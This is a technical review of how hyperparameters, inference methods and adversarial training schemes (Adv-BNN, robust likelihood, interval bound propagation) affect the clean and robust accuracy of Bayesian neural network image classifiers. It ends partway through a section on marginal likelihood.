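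Robust accuracy doesn't follow the posterior's slope. On MNIST, robust and clean accuracy both peak at a prior variance of 1, so there is no trade-off to tune among the networks that learned anything. Feng and colleagues summarise the study as a trade-off in which small priors give robustness but can't fit the data. That describes only the networks with a prior variance of 0.01, which give every image the same prediction, so attacks can't change their output but they are no more accurate than guessing.

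A gentler slope may not help because an attack succeeds when it overcomes the true class's lead, and a narrower prior can shrink that lead along with the slope. In the ReLU network without biases, halving all the weights in three layers divides both by 8, so exactly the same perturbations succeed. When the predictions of sampled networks are averaged, the match is only approximate, because rescaling changes how much each network contributes. Blaas and Roberts doubt this explanation because the loss under attack mostly rises with the Lipschitz constant, but the loss would rise even if the same attacks succeeded. In a problem with two classes, if the true class scores 2 below the other, the loss is 2.13. Multiplying the scores by 8 widens the gap to 16 and raises the loss to 16, though the decision is the same. Minimising the loss under attack is also risky, because its lowest value in both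 experiments, 2.3, belongs to the network that learned nothing. That is the loss from giving each of ten classes a probability of 10%.

Blaas and Roberts also used a weaker attack than they could have. They used averaged gradients, though they added an attack on the network at the posterior's mean weights and reported the strongest result. Attacking the loss of the mean prediction might shrink the 7-point advantage of variance 1 over variance 0.1.

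### The inference method and the size of the network

Changing how we approximate the posterior makes even less difference to robust accuracy. Feng and colleagues compared four methods on the same small convolutional network, an architecture that scans an image with local filters. One of them was function-space variational inference, which measures the distance from the prior between the networks' outputs and not between their weights. On MNIST at a test radius of 0.3 they found:

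| Method | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Average selective accuracy under PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 60.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 27.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 20.3% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3% | 41.9% | 0.6% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary training | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% | not applicable |

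The inference methods differ by up to 39 points under FGSM but hardly differ under PGD. A hyperparameter search that used FGSM to save time would therefore pick function-space inference for an advantage that disappears under PGD, the stronger attack.

The last column measures accuracy when a network can reject the images it is least certain about. Half the test images are clean and half are attacked, and the score is the accuracy on the images that remain, averaged over all rejection rates. Rejecting at random would score 50%, and always rejecting the wrong images would score about 12.5%. HMC is clearly better here, so the inference method can matter when a network can reject images. But on Fashion-MNIST, HMC scores 41.3%, which is worse than random rejection. The comparison also doesn't isolate the inference method, since the mean-field network had a prior variance of 1 and the function-space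 network had 1,000,000.

A larger network didn't improve robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, replacing the small network with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, raised clean accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points for the three methods that can handle it, but accuracy under PGD fell from about 5.4% to between 4.3% and 4.6%.

Theoretical results differ on how width affects robustness. With a fixed σ, the norm bound rises with width, but *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) concludes that wider networks have a lower expected Lipschitz constant. The effect depends a good deal on how the weight variance scales with width, so researchers who vary the width in a search should report whether the prior variance changes with it.

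Width can also interfere with inference. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted a wavy curve to 500 points with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units. With sigmoid activations and 1,000 or more units, mean-field inference returned the prior's predictions whatever the data. Earlier theory predicts this collapse for activations that are symmetric about a point, such as the sigmoid. It didn't occur with ReLU activations or with HMC. Sheinkman and Wade ran no attacks, but a collapsed network would presumably be hard to attack but useless for prediction, like the one at variance 0.01 in Blaas and Roberts's experiment.

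### A flat surface at the standard radius

Feng and colleagues also trained networks with a range of prior variances, learning rates, weight decays (penalties on large weights) and training lengths. They attacked these networks at radii from nearly zero up to the standard ones and plotted the highest and lowest robust accuracy at each radius. The gap between the two was wide at small radii but almost disappeared at the standard radii, because every network failed there.

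This is a serious problem for tuning. If all candidates have a robust accuracy near 0.6% and we measure it on 1,000 validation images, the standard error is about 0.24 points, which is larger than any difference between the Bayesian methods in the table above. The measured differences in robustness will then be mostly noise. Any weighted sum of clean and robust accuracy will rank the networks almost entirely by clean accuracy, however much weight we put on robustness, and the person running the search may believe that the search balanced the two.

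A smaller test radius, say one at which an untuned network still gets about half the images right, makes it easier for the search to tell settings apart. Random seeds contributed to the spread that Feng and colleagues saw, and their plots don't separate the effect of the seeds from that of the settings, or the effect of one setting from another. It's therefore worth training several seeds at a few settings first, to see how large a difference between settings has to be to stand out from the variation between seeds. The ranking may also change with the radius. In *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a Bayesian network had the higher accuracy on MNIST under weak FGSM attacks, but its accuracy dropped sharply as the radius grew. If the intended use involves attacks at the standard radius, no prior variance will be enough, and the network needs training on attacked images.

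### Why one setting at a time is unsafe

*The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters* (Koermer and Klein, 2025) is the most thorough study of how these settings act together, but it did not test adversarial attacks. For each of two simple regression problems, one with a single input and one with two, Koermer and Klein trained 750 networks by ordinary variational inference and another 750 with a different measure of distance between distributions. They spread the 750 combinations evenly over seven settings, including the prior's standard deviation (0.32 to 3.2) and the learning rate, which is the size of each training step (0.0005 to 0.5). They measured prediction error and the quality of the uncertainty intervals, then fitted a statistical model to predict each measure from the settings.

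From that model they computed two numbers for each setting j:

first-order index = Var( E[f | setting j] ) / Var(f)

total index = 1 − Var( E[f | all settings except j] ) / Var(f)

The first-order index is the share of the variation in f that setting j explains by itself, averaged over the others. The total index adds every interaction in which j takes part. For prediction error under ordinary variational inference, with total indices in brackets, they found:

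| Setting | One input | Two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.23 (0.69) | 0.13 (0.81) |
| KL weight | 0.09 (0.39) | 0.01 (0.46) |
| Training steps | 0.08 (0.42) | 0.04 (0.56) |
| Hidden units | 0.04 (0.36) | 0.03 (0.51) |
| Samples per step | 0.03 (0.30) | 0.02 (0.46) |
| Prior standard deviation | 0.01 (0.36) | 0.05 (0.61) |
| Prior mean | 0.01 (0.26) | 0.00 (0.42) |

The first-order indices add up to 0.49 for one input and 0.28 for two, so interactions account for about half of the variation in the first case and nearly three quarters in the second. The prior's standard deviation explains 1% to 5% of the variation by itself and 36% to 61% when its interactions are included. The value that worked best on average was near 1 on one problem and near the bottom of the range on the other, so there is no good default to recommend.

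Some of the interactions are easy to understand. The ELBO penalises a weight's mean m by m²/(2σ²), where σ² is the prior variance, and the KL weight α multiplies this penalty, so doubling both α and σ² leaves it unchanged. The learning rate and the number of steps also interact, because a lower learning rate needs more steps. Suppose a network has 70% robust accuracy at some small radius. Lowering the learning rate alone gives 60%, because training stops too early, and adding steps alone gives 68%, but making both changes gives 78%. Someone who tunes one setting at a time would reject both changes and stay at 70%.

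Koermer and Klein's problems are far from image classification, so their exact shares can't be assumed to hold for robust accuracy. But robust accuracy depends on the same trained weights, so the settings probably interact in their effect on it too.

### Temperature, dropout and learning rate

Recent work on the remaining settings mostly doesn't test Bayesian networks under a correct attack, which is the test we would want. One such setting is the temperature T in posterior tempering, which raises the posterior density to the power 1/T. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) describes the finding that "cold" posteriors, with T below 1, often predict better. *Priors Matter* (2025) found the same in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Neither paper tests attacks. With a Gaussian prior of variance σ², a tempered posterior is the same as one that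 counts each training example 1/T times and has a prior variance of T·σ². At T = 0.25, every example counts four times and the prior variance falls to a quarter. Temperature is therefore another setting that we can't tune separately from the prior. As T approaches zero, the posterior shrinks towards a single set of weights, which is what an ordinary network has. Ordinary networks also fail at the standard radius, so lowering T probably won't make a Bayesian one robust.

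The softmax temperature is a different quantity, which divides the raw scores before they become probabilities. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that networks trained at a high softmax temperature resisted ordinary PGD but not targeted attacks, which push the image towards one chosen wrong class. The tests with ordinary PGD had therefore overestimated the networks' robustness.

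*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) compared a dropout rate of 0.5 with no dropout in neural networks that detect computer intrusions. Attacks succeeded about equally often in both cases, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. However, the networks were not Bayesian, and Feng and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 throughout their main comparison, so how the rate affects robustness in Monte Carlo dropout remains an open question.

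The learning rate has a clearer effect, but its direction depends on the attacker. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained ordinary networks on clean images and attacked them without access to their weights. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness by up to 64% against transfer attacks, which prepare the altered image on a substitute network. Raising it improved robustness by up to 28% against query attacks, which test altered images on the target itself. They attribute this to higher learning rates producing smoother networks. A smoother network takes a larger perturbation to fool, but it also resembles the attacker's substitute more closely, so images that fool the substitute are more likely to fool the target. Robust accuracy counts the worst perturbation, so resistance to transfer attacks alone should count for little when tuning for it.

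A more direct approach is to limit the slope of the trained network instead of relying on the prior to do so. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two ordinary networks with about 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with an enforced Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The constrained network lost accuracy more gradually as the attack grew stronger. This is better evidence for the Lipschitz argument than any of the experiments with priors, because the two networks had about the same clean accuracy.

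Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, do something similar for Bayesian layers. They divide the mean and width of every weight's distribution by an estimate of the layer's norm, which keeps the norm near 1 before and after training. They constrain only the two Bayesian layers at the end of a large pretrained network, so an attacker can still exploit the layers before them. They also test only transfer attacks, prepared on a separate ResNet-50, so their results don't show how the network would perform under direct attack.

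## The settings that robust training adds

No prior or inference method makes a Bayesian network robust at the standard test radii, so training has to include attacked inputs. The methods below all do this by changing the likelihood term of the ELBO. They differ in how they alter the input and how they combine the altered and clean versions, and each adds several hyperparameters.

### An ELBO on attacked inputs

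Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ADV-BNN*, replaced every training image in the ELBO with its worst version inside the training radius ε:

Σᵢ min E[log p(yᵢ | x′ᵢ, θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)), where each x′ᵢ stays within ε of xᵢ

In each round of training, the program takes ten PGD steps to search for the version of each image that gives the highest loss, drawing a new set of weights from q at every step. It then draws another set of weights, computes the loss on the altered images and updates the centre and width of each weight's distribution.

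Liu and colleagues found that the KL term could be too strong for a small dataset or a large network, so they multiplied it by a KL weight α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1/50 has the same effect as keeping the full KL term and counting every image 50 times. The 5,000 training images in STL-10, a dataset of 96 × 96-pixel photographs, then count as 250,000, so the approximate posterior depends less on the prior.

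They set these values by hand (ImageNet-143 is a subset of the ImageNet photographs with 143 classes):

| Dataset | Training radius | Prior standard deviation | KL weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/256 | 0.05 | 1 |
| STL-10 | 8/256 | 0.15 | 1/50 |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1/50 |

Liu and colleagues say that they did not tune the values very hard, and they describe the prior's standard deviation, σ, as "not sensitive". The table can't confirm this, because α changes along with σ. The penalty on a weight's centre is proportional to α/σ², so α = 1/50 with σ = 0.15 penalises the centres as much as α = 1 with σ = 1.06, and 1.06 is about twenty times the standard deviation for CIFAR-10.

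On CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN reached 79.7% clean accuracy and 45.4% accuracy under PGD at a test radius of 0.035, while ordinary adversarial training reached 80.3% and 31.1%. On STL-10, Adv-BNN reached 59.9% and 37.6%, and ordinary adversarial training reached 63.2% and 27.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest lowering α to recover the lost clean accuracy, but they report accuracies for only one α per dataset, so it is unknown how much robust accuracy this would lose.

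### What a stronger attack showed

The attack behind these figures used one set of weights per step, which makes its direction noisy. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over several sets at each step and ran 150 steps. On STL-10, Adv-BNN's accuracy fell from 37.6% to 30.3% at a test radius of 0.035 and from 21.1% to 8.6% at 0.07. Zimmermann also retuned the ordinary network's adversarial training, and retrained Adv-BNN with the averaged attack in its training loop. With the strongest available attack on each network, which is plain PGD for the ordinary ones, the results are:

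| Network | Clean | Test radius 0.035 | Test radius 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original settings | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Ordinary, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, retrained with the averaged attack | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Zimmermann concluded that there is no strong evidence that Adv-BNN is more robust than ordinary adversarial training. That is right for robust accuracy alone, but retuning the ordinary network lowered its clean accuracy by 9.3 points while raising its robust accuracy at a radius of 0.035 by 3.2 points. Adv-BNN has 6.0 points more clean accuracy than the retuned network and only 0.3 points less robust accuracy at that radius. The 0.3-point difference is within sampling error, because each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points with 8,000 test images.

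Clean accuracy falls from the top row to the bottom, while robust accuracy rises at both radii, so all four networks are on the Pareto front. Which method looks better therefore depends on how much we value robust accuracy and how each side tuned its network.

The ranking is also provisional. The averaged attack still raises the mean of the losses, which Feng and colleagues consider a weaker target than the loss of the mean prediction. The figures in the two Adv-BNN rows may therefore be too high. The figures for the original ordinary network come from Liu and colleagues, who used 20 PGD steps. Zimmermann left out CIFAR-10, where Adv-BNN's lead was 14 points, because of problems in the published code.

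### The robust likelihood

Adv-BNN's objective has no separate term for the clean image, so a user who wants more clean accuracy can only change the training radius or the KL term. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, added a direct control. They treat the attack radius as random. It is zero with probability λ, the clean weight, and equal to the training radius otherwise. Averaging over the two cases gives the robust likelihood

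p(y | x, θ) = λ · p_clean + (1 − λ) · p_worst

where p_clean is the probability that the network gives the true label on the unaltered image, and p_worst is the lowest probability it gives that label anywhere within the training radius. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary likelihood. Because the change is in the likelihood and not in the inference algorithm, it works with HMC as well as with variational inference.

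The worst case here is also harsher than in Adv-BNN, because p_worst allows a different perturbation for each set of weights, while Adv-BNN uses one perturbation that has to do damage on average over the posterior.

Training minimises minus the logarithm of the mixture, which is quite different from mixing two losses. Suppose that p_clean = 0.9, p_worst = 0.1 and λ = 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 · 0.9 + 0.75 · 0.1 = 0.3, and the loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. If we averaged the logarithms instead, the loss would be 0.25 · 0.105 + 0.75 · 2.303 = 1.75. The two grow further apart as the attack gets stronger:

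| p_worst | Loss of the mixture | Average of the losses | Share of the mixture's gradient from the attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.75 | 25% |
| 0.001 | 1.49 | 5.21 | 0.3% |

The mixture can't fall below λ · p_clean. With λ = 0.25 and p_clean = 0.9, its loss can't exceed −ln(0.25 · 0.9) = 1.49, however badly the attack damages the prediction. The average of the losses has no such limit. In the mixture, λ sets the maximum loss as well as the weight on the clean prediction.

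The last column shows the effect on training. The gradient of the mixture's loss combines the gradients on the clean and attacked images, each weighted by its share of the mixture. At p_worst = 0.1, the attacked image supplies 0.075 of the 0.3, or a quarter. The clean image therefore gets three quarters of the weight, even though a λ of 0.25 nominally gives it only a quarter. When p_worst is tiny, the attacked image gets almost no weight, so training does little to defend it. This could be useful for images that no network could defend, but it could also end the defense too early for images that the network could have learned to defend.

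The cap on the loss also drops quickly as λ rises. At λ = 0.75, a network that assigns probability 0.9 to the correct class of a clean image has a loss of at most 0.39 on that image, however badly it performs under attack.

The worst perturbation differs from label to label, so the robust likelihood usually sums to less than 1 over all the labels, even though Wicker and colleagues describe it as a well-defined probability. The shortfall does no harm in training, but it is one reason not to choose λ by marginal likelihood.

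### Interval bound propagation

Finding p_worst exactly is NP-complete even for a single set of weights. PGD can only overestimate it. Wicker and colleagues instead use interval bound propagation, which gives a value that p_worst can't fall below. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, developed it into a practical training method for ordinary networks. It pushes a box of possible values through the network:

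1. Give each pixel an interval with its original value as the centre μ and the training radius as the half-width r.
2. At a layer with weight matrix W and bias b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.
3. Apply the activation function to both ends of each interval. This is valid for functions that never decrease, such as the ReLU.
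4. Repeat until the last layer, which gives an interval for the raw score of each class.
5. Take the lowest score for the true class and the highest for every other class, and apply the softmax. The result is a lower bound on p_worst.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and the radius is 0.1. One hidden unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, which has centre 0.7 and half-width 0.3, so it lies between 0.4 and 1.0. Another computes 2x₂ − x₁, which has centre 0.1 and half-width 0.3, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.4, or between 0 and 0.4 after the ReLU. The true class's score is the sum of the two units' outputs, and the other class's score is always 0.5. The lower bound on the sum is 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, which is below 0.5, so we can't certify the image with these bounds.

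In fact the image is safe. The first unit reaches 0.4 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 0.4, and the second unit is then 0.4, not 0. The two minima can't happen together, and the true minimum of the sum is 0.6. Interval bounds lose this kind of information at every layer, so they are often very loose for networks that were not trained with them.

Training on the bounds makes them much tighter. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to show that the error under attack was at most 8.21%, and a solver that needs far more computation gave a limit of 8.05%. The method is also fast, which matters in a search that has to train many networks. One pass through the MNIST training data took 3.5 seconds for a small network, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

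To certify a Bayesian network, Wicker and colleagues run the procedure once for each sampled set of weights. They average the lower bounds for the true class and the upper bounds for each other class. The image is certified if the true class still has the highest average. This certificate holds for that fixed list of samples, so it is easier to obtain than the later certificate from Wicker and colleagues (2023), which divides the posterior into boxes. If the network draws new weights for every prediction, the guarantee is only statistical.

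### Certified accuracies, λ and the training radius

Wicker and colleagues used λ = 0.25 throughout, with a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Certified robust accuracy reached about 75% on MNIST, 73% on Fashion-MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. The best results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 came from SWAG, an inference method that fits a bell curve to the weights that ordinary training passes through.

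Networks trained on MNIST with p_worst computed by PGD kept about 80% accuracy under PGD, but their certified accuracy was zero. Training with interval bounds gave similar clean accuracy and similar accuracy under PGD. A search that measures robustness by certified accuracy would therefore always select interval bounds, but accuracy under PGD would give no reason to prefer them. Loose bounds alone could produce a certified accuracy of zero, so the PGD-trained networks aren't necessarily fragile.

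The 75% result is below the 97.8% of MNIST digits that Gowal and colleagues had certified at the same radius three years earlier with an ordinary network. Their network was convolutional, while the Bayesian ones had a single hidden layer of 512 units, so the gap cannot be attributed to the Bayesian approach alone. The CIFAR-10 result is also weak evidence of robustness at the usual test radius of 8/255, which is eight times larger. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, an ordinary network trained at a radius of 1/255 had 86.8% accuracy at a test radius of 1/255 but only 20.5% at 8/255.

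The supplement to the 2021 paper tests λ at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on MNIST, and the effect depends heavily on the inference method. When training used PGD, SWAG gained about 20 points of accuracy under attack each time λ fell by 0.25, while HMC and two of the variational methods hardly changed. When training used interval bounds, the certified accuracy of Bayes by Backprop, a standard form of mean-field variational inference, rose by about 50 points as λ fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The cap on the penalty may explain part of this, since at 0.75 the penalty for ignoring attacks is small. SWAG was still improving at 0.25, the lowest value tested, so its most robust setting may be lower.

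The clean weight means something different in other training methods. Gowal and colleagues mix losses, whereas Wicker and colleagues mix probabilities. Gowal and colleagues lower the weight on the clean loss from 1 to 1/2 during training, but that 1/2 can't simply replace Wicker and colleagues' 0.25, because a mixture of losses has no cap.

Wicker and colleagues also varied the training radius, with the test radius fixed at 0.1. With interval bounds, a smaller training radius lowered certified accuracy, and a much larger one hurt the variational methods. With PGD, a training radius of 0.15 hurt SWAG and Bayes by Backprop, perhaps because 512 hidden units were too few, but barely affected HMC. In the main experiments, the radius grew linearly during training to 10% above its nominal value, so networks with a nominal radius of 0.1 trained at up to 0.11. Gowal and colleagues' best network for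 a test radius of 0.1 was trained at 0.2.

The schedules for these gradual changes are also settings. Gowal and colleagues found that they had to raise the radius slowly from zero. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) states that finding the right schedule for each new dataset takes extensive experiments.

The radius can also vary randomly during training. Wicker and colleagues tried a Rayleigh distribution with scale 0.1 and an exponential distribution with mean 0.1, drawing ten radii per batch. With PGD, robust accuracy rose by about 4 and 5 points on average, respectively. With interval bounds, both distributions did worse than the original choice between zero and 0.1. One likely reason is that 61% of the Rayleigh draws and 37% of the exponential draws exceed 0.1, and interval bounds loosen as the radius grows.

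### An attacker who behaves at random

The robust likelihood assumes that the attacker always finds the worst perturbation. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua drop this assumption in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*. They describe the attacker by a channel, a probability distribution over the altered inputs x′ that could result from a clean input x. The likelihood of a label is its average probability over the channel:

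p(y | x, θ) = E[p(y | x′, θ)], with x′ drawn from the channel

A channel that leaves the image unchanged with probability λ and otherwise returns the worst perturbation gives exactly Wicker and colleagues' mixture. If the channel always returns the worst perturbation and a single set of weights replaces the posterior, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

The ELBO needs the logarithm of this average, and estimating that from a few random samples gives a biased gradient. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua therefore move the logarithm inside the average:

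E[log p(y | x′, θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)), with the first term summed over the training data and averaged over θ from q

By Jensen's inequality, this is never larger than the original objective, so it is still a lower bound. But it averages the losses again. In the example with p_clean = 0.9 and p_worst = 0.1, the loss goes back from 1.20 to 1.75, and it is no longer capped. The supplement describes another estimator that keeps the logarithm outside the average. It weights each altered image by the probability that the network still gives the true label, as the gradient of the mixture also does.

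The user has to choose the channel. The simplest one takes a single gradient step of fixed length and adds Gaussian noise:

x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖ + noise

The user still has to choose the step length, the amount of noise and the loss L. A mixed channel returns the clean image with noise 40% of the time and otherwise takes a step of length 1 on one of three losses, each with probability 20%. A learned channel uses a second neural network, trained alongside the classifier to produce damaging perturbations. On MNIST, the mixed channel raised the training time per batch from 2.48 to 4.69 milliseconds.

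The share of clean images in each batch turned out to matter a great deal. The test used PGD with 50 steps and allowed changes of total length 2, where length is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes:

| Training batches, one-step channel | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Half attacked, half clean | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Clean images only | 0.96 | 0.06 |

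Increasing the share of clean images to one half raised both accuracies, so the top two rows show no trade-off. The gain in clean accuracy is more certain, because the 0.67 had a standard deviation of 0.06 over three test sets. The effect was larger for the learned channel, where clean accuracy rose from 0.59 on attacked images alone to 0.96 on an equal mix.

This probably happens because the one-step attack always moves the image by the full length, so a network trained only on attacked images never trains on an ordinary digit. A true worst-case search doesn't have this problem because its candidates include the unaltered image. A low λ in the robust likelihood should therefore harm clean accuracy less than a low share of clean images with a one-step channel.

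The channel noise also seemed to help. Conventional adversarial training, which used the same equal mix without noise, reached an accuracy of only 0.87 on clean digits and 0.14 under PGD. But a nine-point loss of clean accuracy from an equal mix is strange on digits this easy. The ordinary MNIST networks that Gowal and colleagues trained on PGD attacks misclassified under 1% of clean digits, so the baseline here may have had poor settings.

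### Which way each setting pushes

The training radius has the clearest effect, although the best evidence comes from ordinary networks. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at five radii and tested each version with 20-step PGD:

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Test radius 4/255 | Test radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
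| 1/255 | 93.09% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

The first increase in training radius, from 0 to 1/255, lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raises robust accuracy at a test radius of 8/255 by 20.5 points. The last increase lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.5 points, or by just 0.2 points if the attacks reach only 4/255. A search range for the training radius should therefore include values well below the test radius and values slightly above it.

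The training radius and the clean weight have partly overlapping effects. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* cites a 2020 study in which ordinary adversarial training matched the accuracy-robustness trade-off of more elaborate losses by changing only its radius. With a small budget, it makes sense to search the radius first and hold the clean weight at a moderate value. But this shortcut is untested for Bayesian networks, and λ has a strong effect with some inference methods, so it is worth checking at least two values of λ.

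The table below gives the likely direction of each setting. Most rows rest on one or two datasets, and several on ordinary networks.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training radius | Falls | Rises until about the test radius, and may then fall | *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, ordinary networks; Wicker and colleagues, certified accuracy |
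| Random instead of fixed training radius | Rose 3.5 points in an ordinary network | Rose 4 to 5 points with PGD on MNIST; fell with interval bounds; fell 3.9 points at 8/255 in the ordinary network | Wicker and colleagues; *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* |
| Higher clean weight λ | Should rise | Falls sharply with SWAG under PGD training and Bayes by Backprop under interval bounds; hardly changes with HMC under PGD training | Wicker and colleagues, MNIST; for clean accuracy, ordinary networks only |
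| More clean images per batch | Rises up to one half, then flat | Rises up to one half, collapses at 100% | *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, MNIST |
| Noise added to attacked images | Rose 9 points | Rose 53 points | *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, against a doubtful baseline |
| Lower KL weight α | Should rise | Unknown | A suggestion by Liu and colleagues, without figures |
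| Wider prior | Little change | Little change | A remark by Liu and colleagues, who changed α at the same time |
| Averaged gradients in the training attack | Fell 6.7 points | Rose 0.9 points at 0.035 and 4.8 at 0.07 | Zimmermann, STL-10 |
| Interval bounds instead of PGD in training | Similar | Similar under PGD; certified accuracy rose from zero to as much as 75% | Wicker and colleagues, MNIST |

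## Why marginal likelihood does not choose the balance

The marginal likelihood is a Bayesian criterion for choosing hyperparameters that needs no validation set. It doesn't work for the clean weight λ and the training radius, because it is never higher for training on attacked inputs than for training on clean ones, whatever the data. Someone therefore still has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

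### A penalty for needless complexity

The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the probability that a network with weights drawn at random from the prior would produce the training labels:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) · p(θ) dθ

The marginal likelihood p(D) is the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule. To choose hyperparameters, we compute p(D) for each candidate setting and keep the setting with the highest value.

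The integral penalises complexity because a model that can produce many different datasets can't give a high probability to each of them. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, give the example of data on a straight line. A model with one slope and a polynomial with 100 coefficients can both fit the line, but a random draw from the polynomial's prior almost never looks like one, so the simpler model has the higher evidence. For a single weight, the evidence is roughly

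p(D) ≈ p(D | best θ) · (posterior width / prior width)

The Occam factor is the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's width. If the posterior has a width of 0.1, widening the prior from 1 to 10 lowers the factor from 0.1 to 0.01, so the evidence falls tenfold unless the wider prior allows a better fit.

### Estimating it for a neural network

For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the marginal likelihood has an exact formula, and *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) uses it to choose its prior scales. Neural networks have no such formula, and estimating the marginal likelihood by averaging the likelihood over random draws from the prior fails because almost none of the draws fit the data.

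The usual substitute is Laplace's method, which fits a bell curve to the posterior around its peak θ*:

log p(D) ≈ log p(D | θ*) + log p(θ*) − ½ · log |H / 2π|

H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log [p(D | θ) · p(θ)] at the peak. A sharp peak has a large determinant |H|, which lowers the estimate of the marginal likelihood. For a layer of 512 × 512 weights, the matching block of H has 69 billion entries. In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) build H from first derivatives only and approximate each layer's block by combining two small matrices. In this example, the two matrices have about 524,000 entries in total.

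Their program adjusts a separate prior variance for each layer during training and takes about twice as long as a single ordinary run. On CIFAR-10, it raised a residual network's clean accuracy to 86.1%, from 83.7% with conventionally chosen settings. Across about 40 architectures on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between marginal likelihood and test accuracy was 97%, but it was only 69% on Fashion-MNIST.

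Another substitute is the ELBO, a lower bound on log p(D) that variational inference already computes. However, Immer and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to set hyperparameters with it gave worse results. Many researchers instead try out different settings. *Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models with uncertainty quantification* (2026), which predicts errors in airflow simulations, chose its prior width from a sweep of 48 configurations.

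### Evidence and later predictions

Lotfi and colleagues object that the evidence measures how well the prior predicts the training data, when what we want to know is how well the posterior predicts new data. The difference is easiest to see if we split the evidence into a sum:

log p(D) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The last terms of the log marginal likelihood resemble a test on new data, but the first terms, which measure how well the model predicts with almost no data, count just as much. In one experiment, 100 points came from a curve made of nine frequencies. A model with three frequencies had a log marginal likelihood of 53.8, while a model with all nine had 28.9, even though the larger model fitted the true curve much better. It would have taken 297 points for the larger model to have the higher marginal likelihood.

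They also repeated the architecture comparison with a fixed prior variance. With a narrow prior, higher marginal likelihood went with higher test accuracy. With wide priors the correlation was negative, although the prior's width hardly affected accuracy. Tuning each layer's prior variance, as Immer and colleagues do, made the correlation positive again. The two papers therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, because the Laplace estimate can rank architectures, but only after it has been used to tune the priors. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reviews the criticisms and still describes the marginal likelihood as a reasonable approach to model selection.

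Lotfi and colleagues partly remedy this by dropping the first m − 1 terms of the sum. The resulting conditional marginal likelihood favored the nine-frequency model, 28.9 to 11.45, and was associated with higher accuracy for both wide and narrow priors. The remaining terms still measure only how well the model predicts clean data.

### Clean data and fragile features

The likelihood depends on the network's output only at the training images. Two networks with the same outputs there have the same likelihood, even if one of them changes its decision a tiny distance from one of those images.

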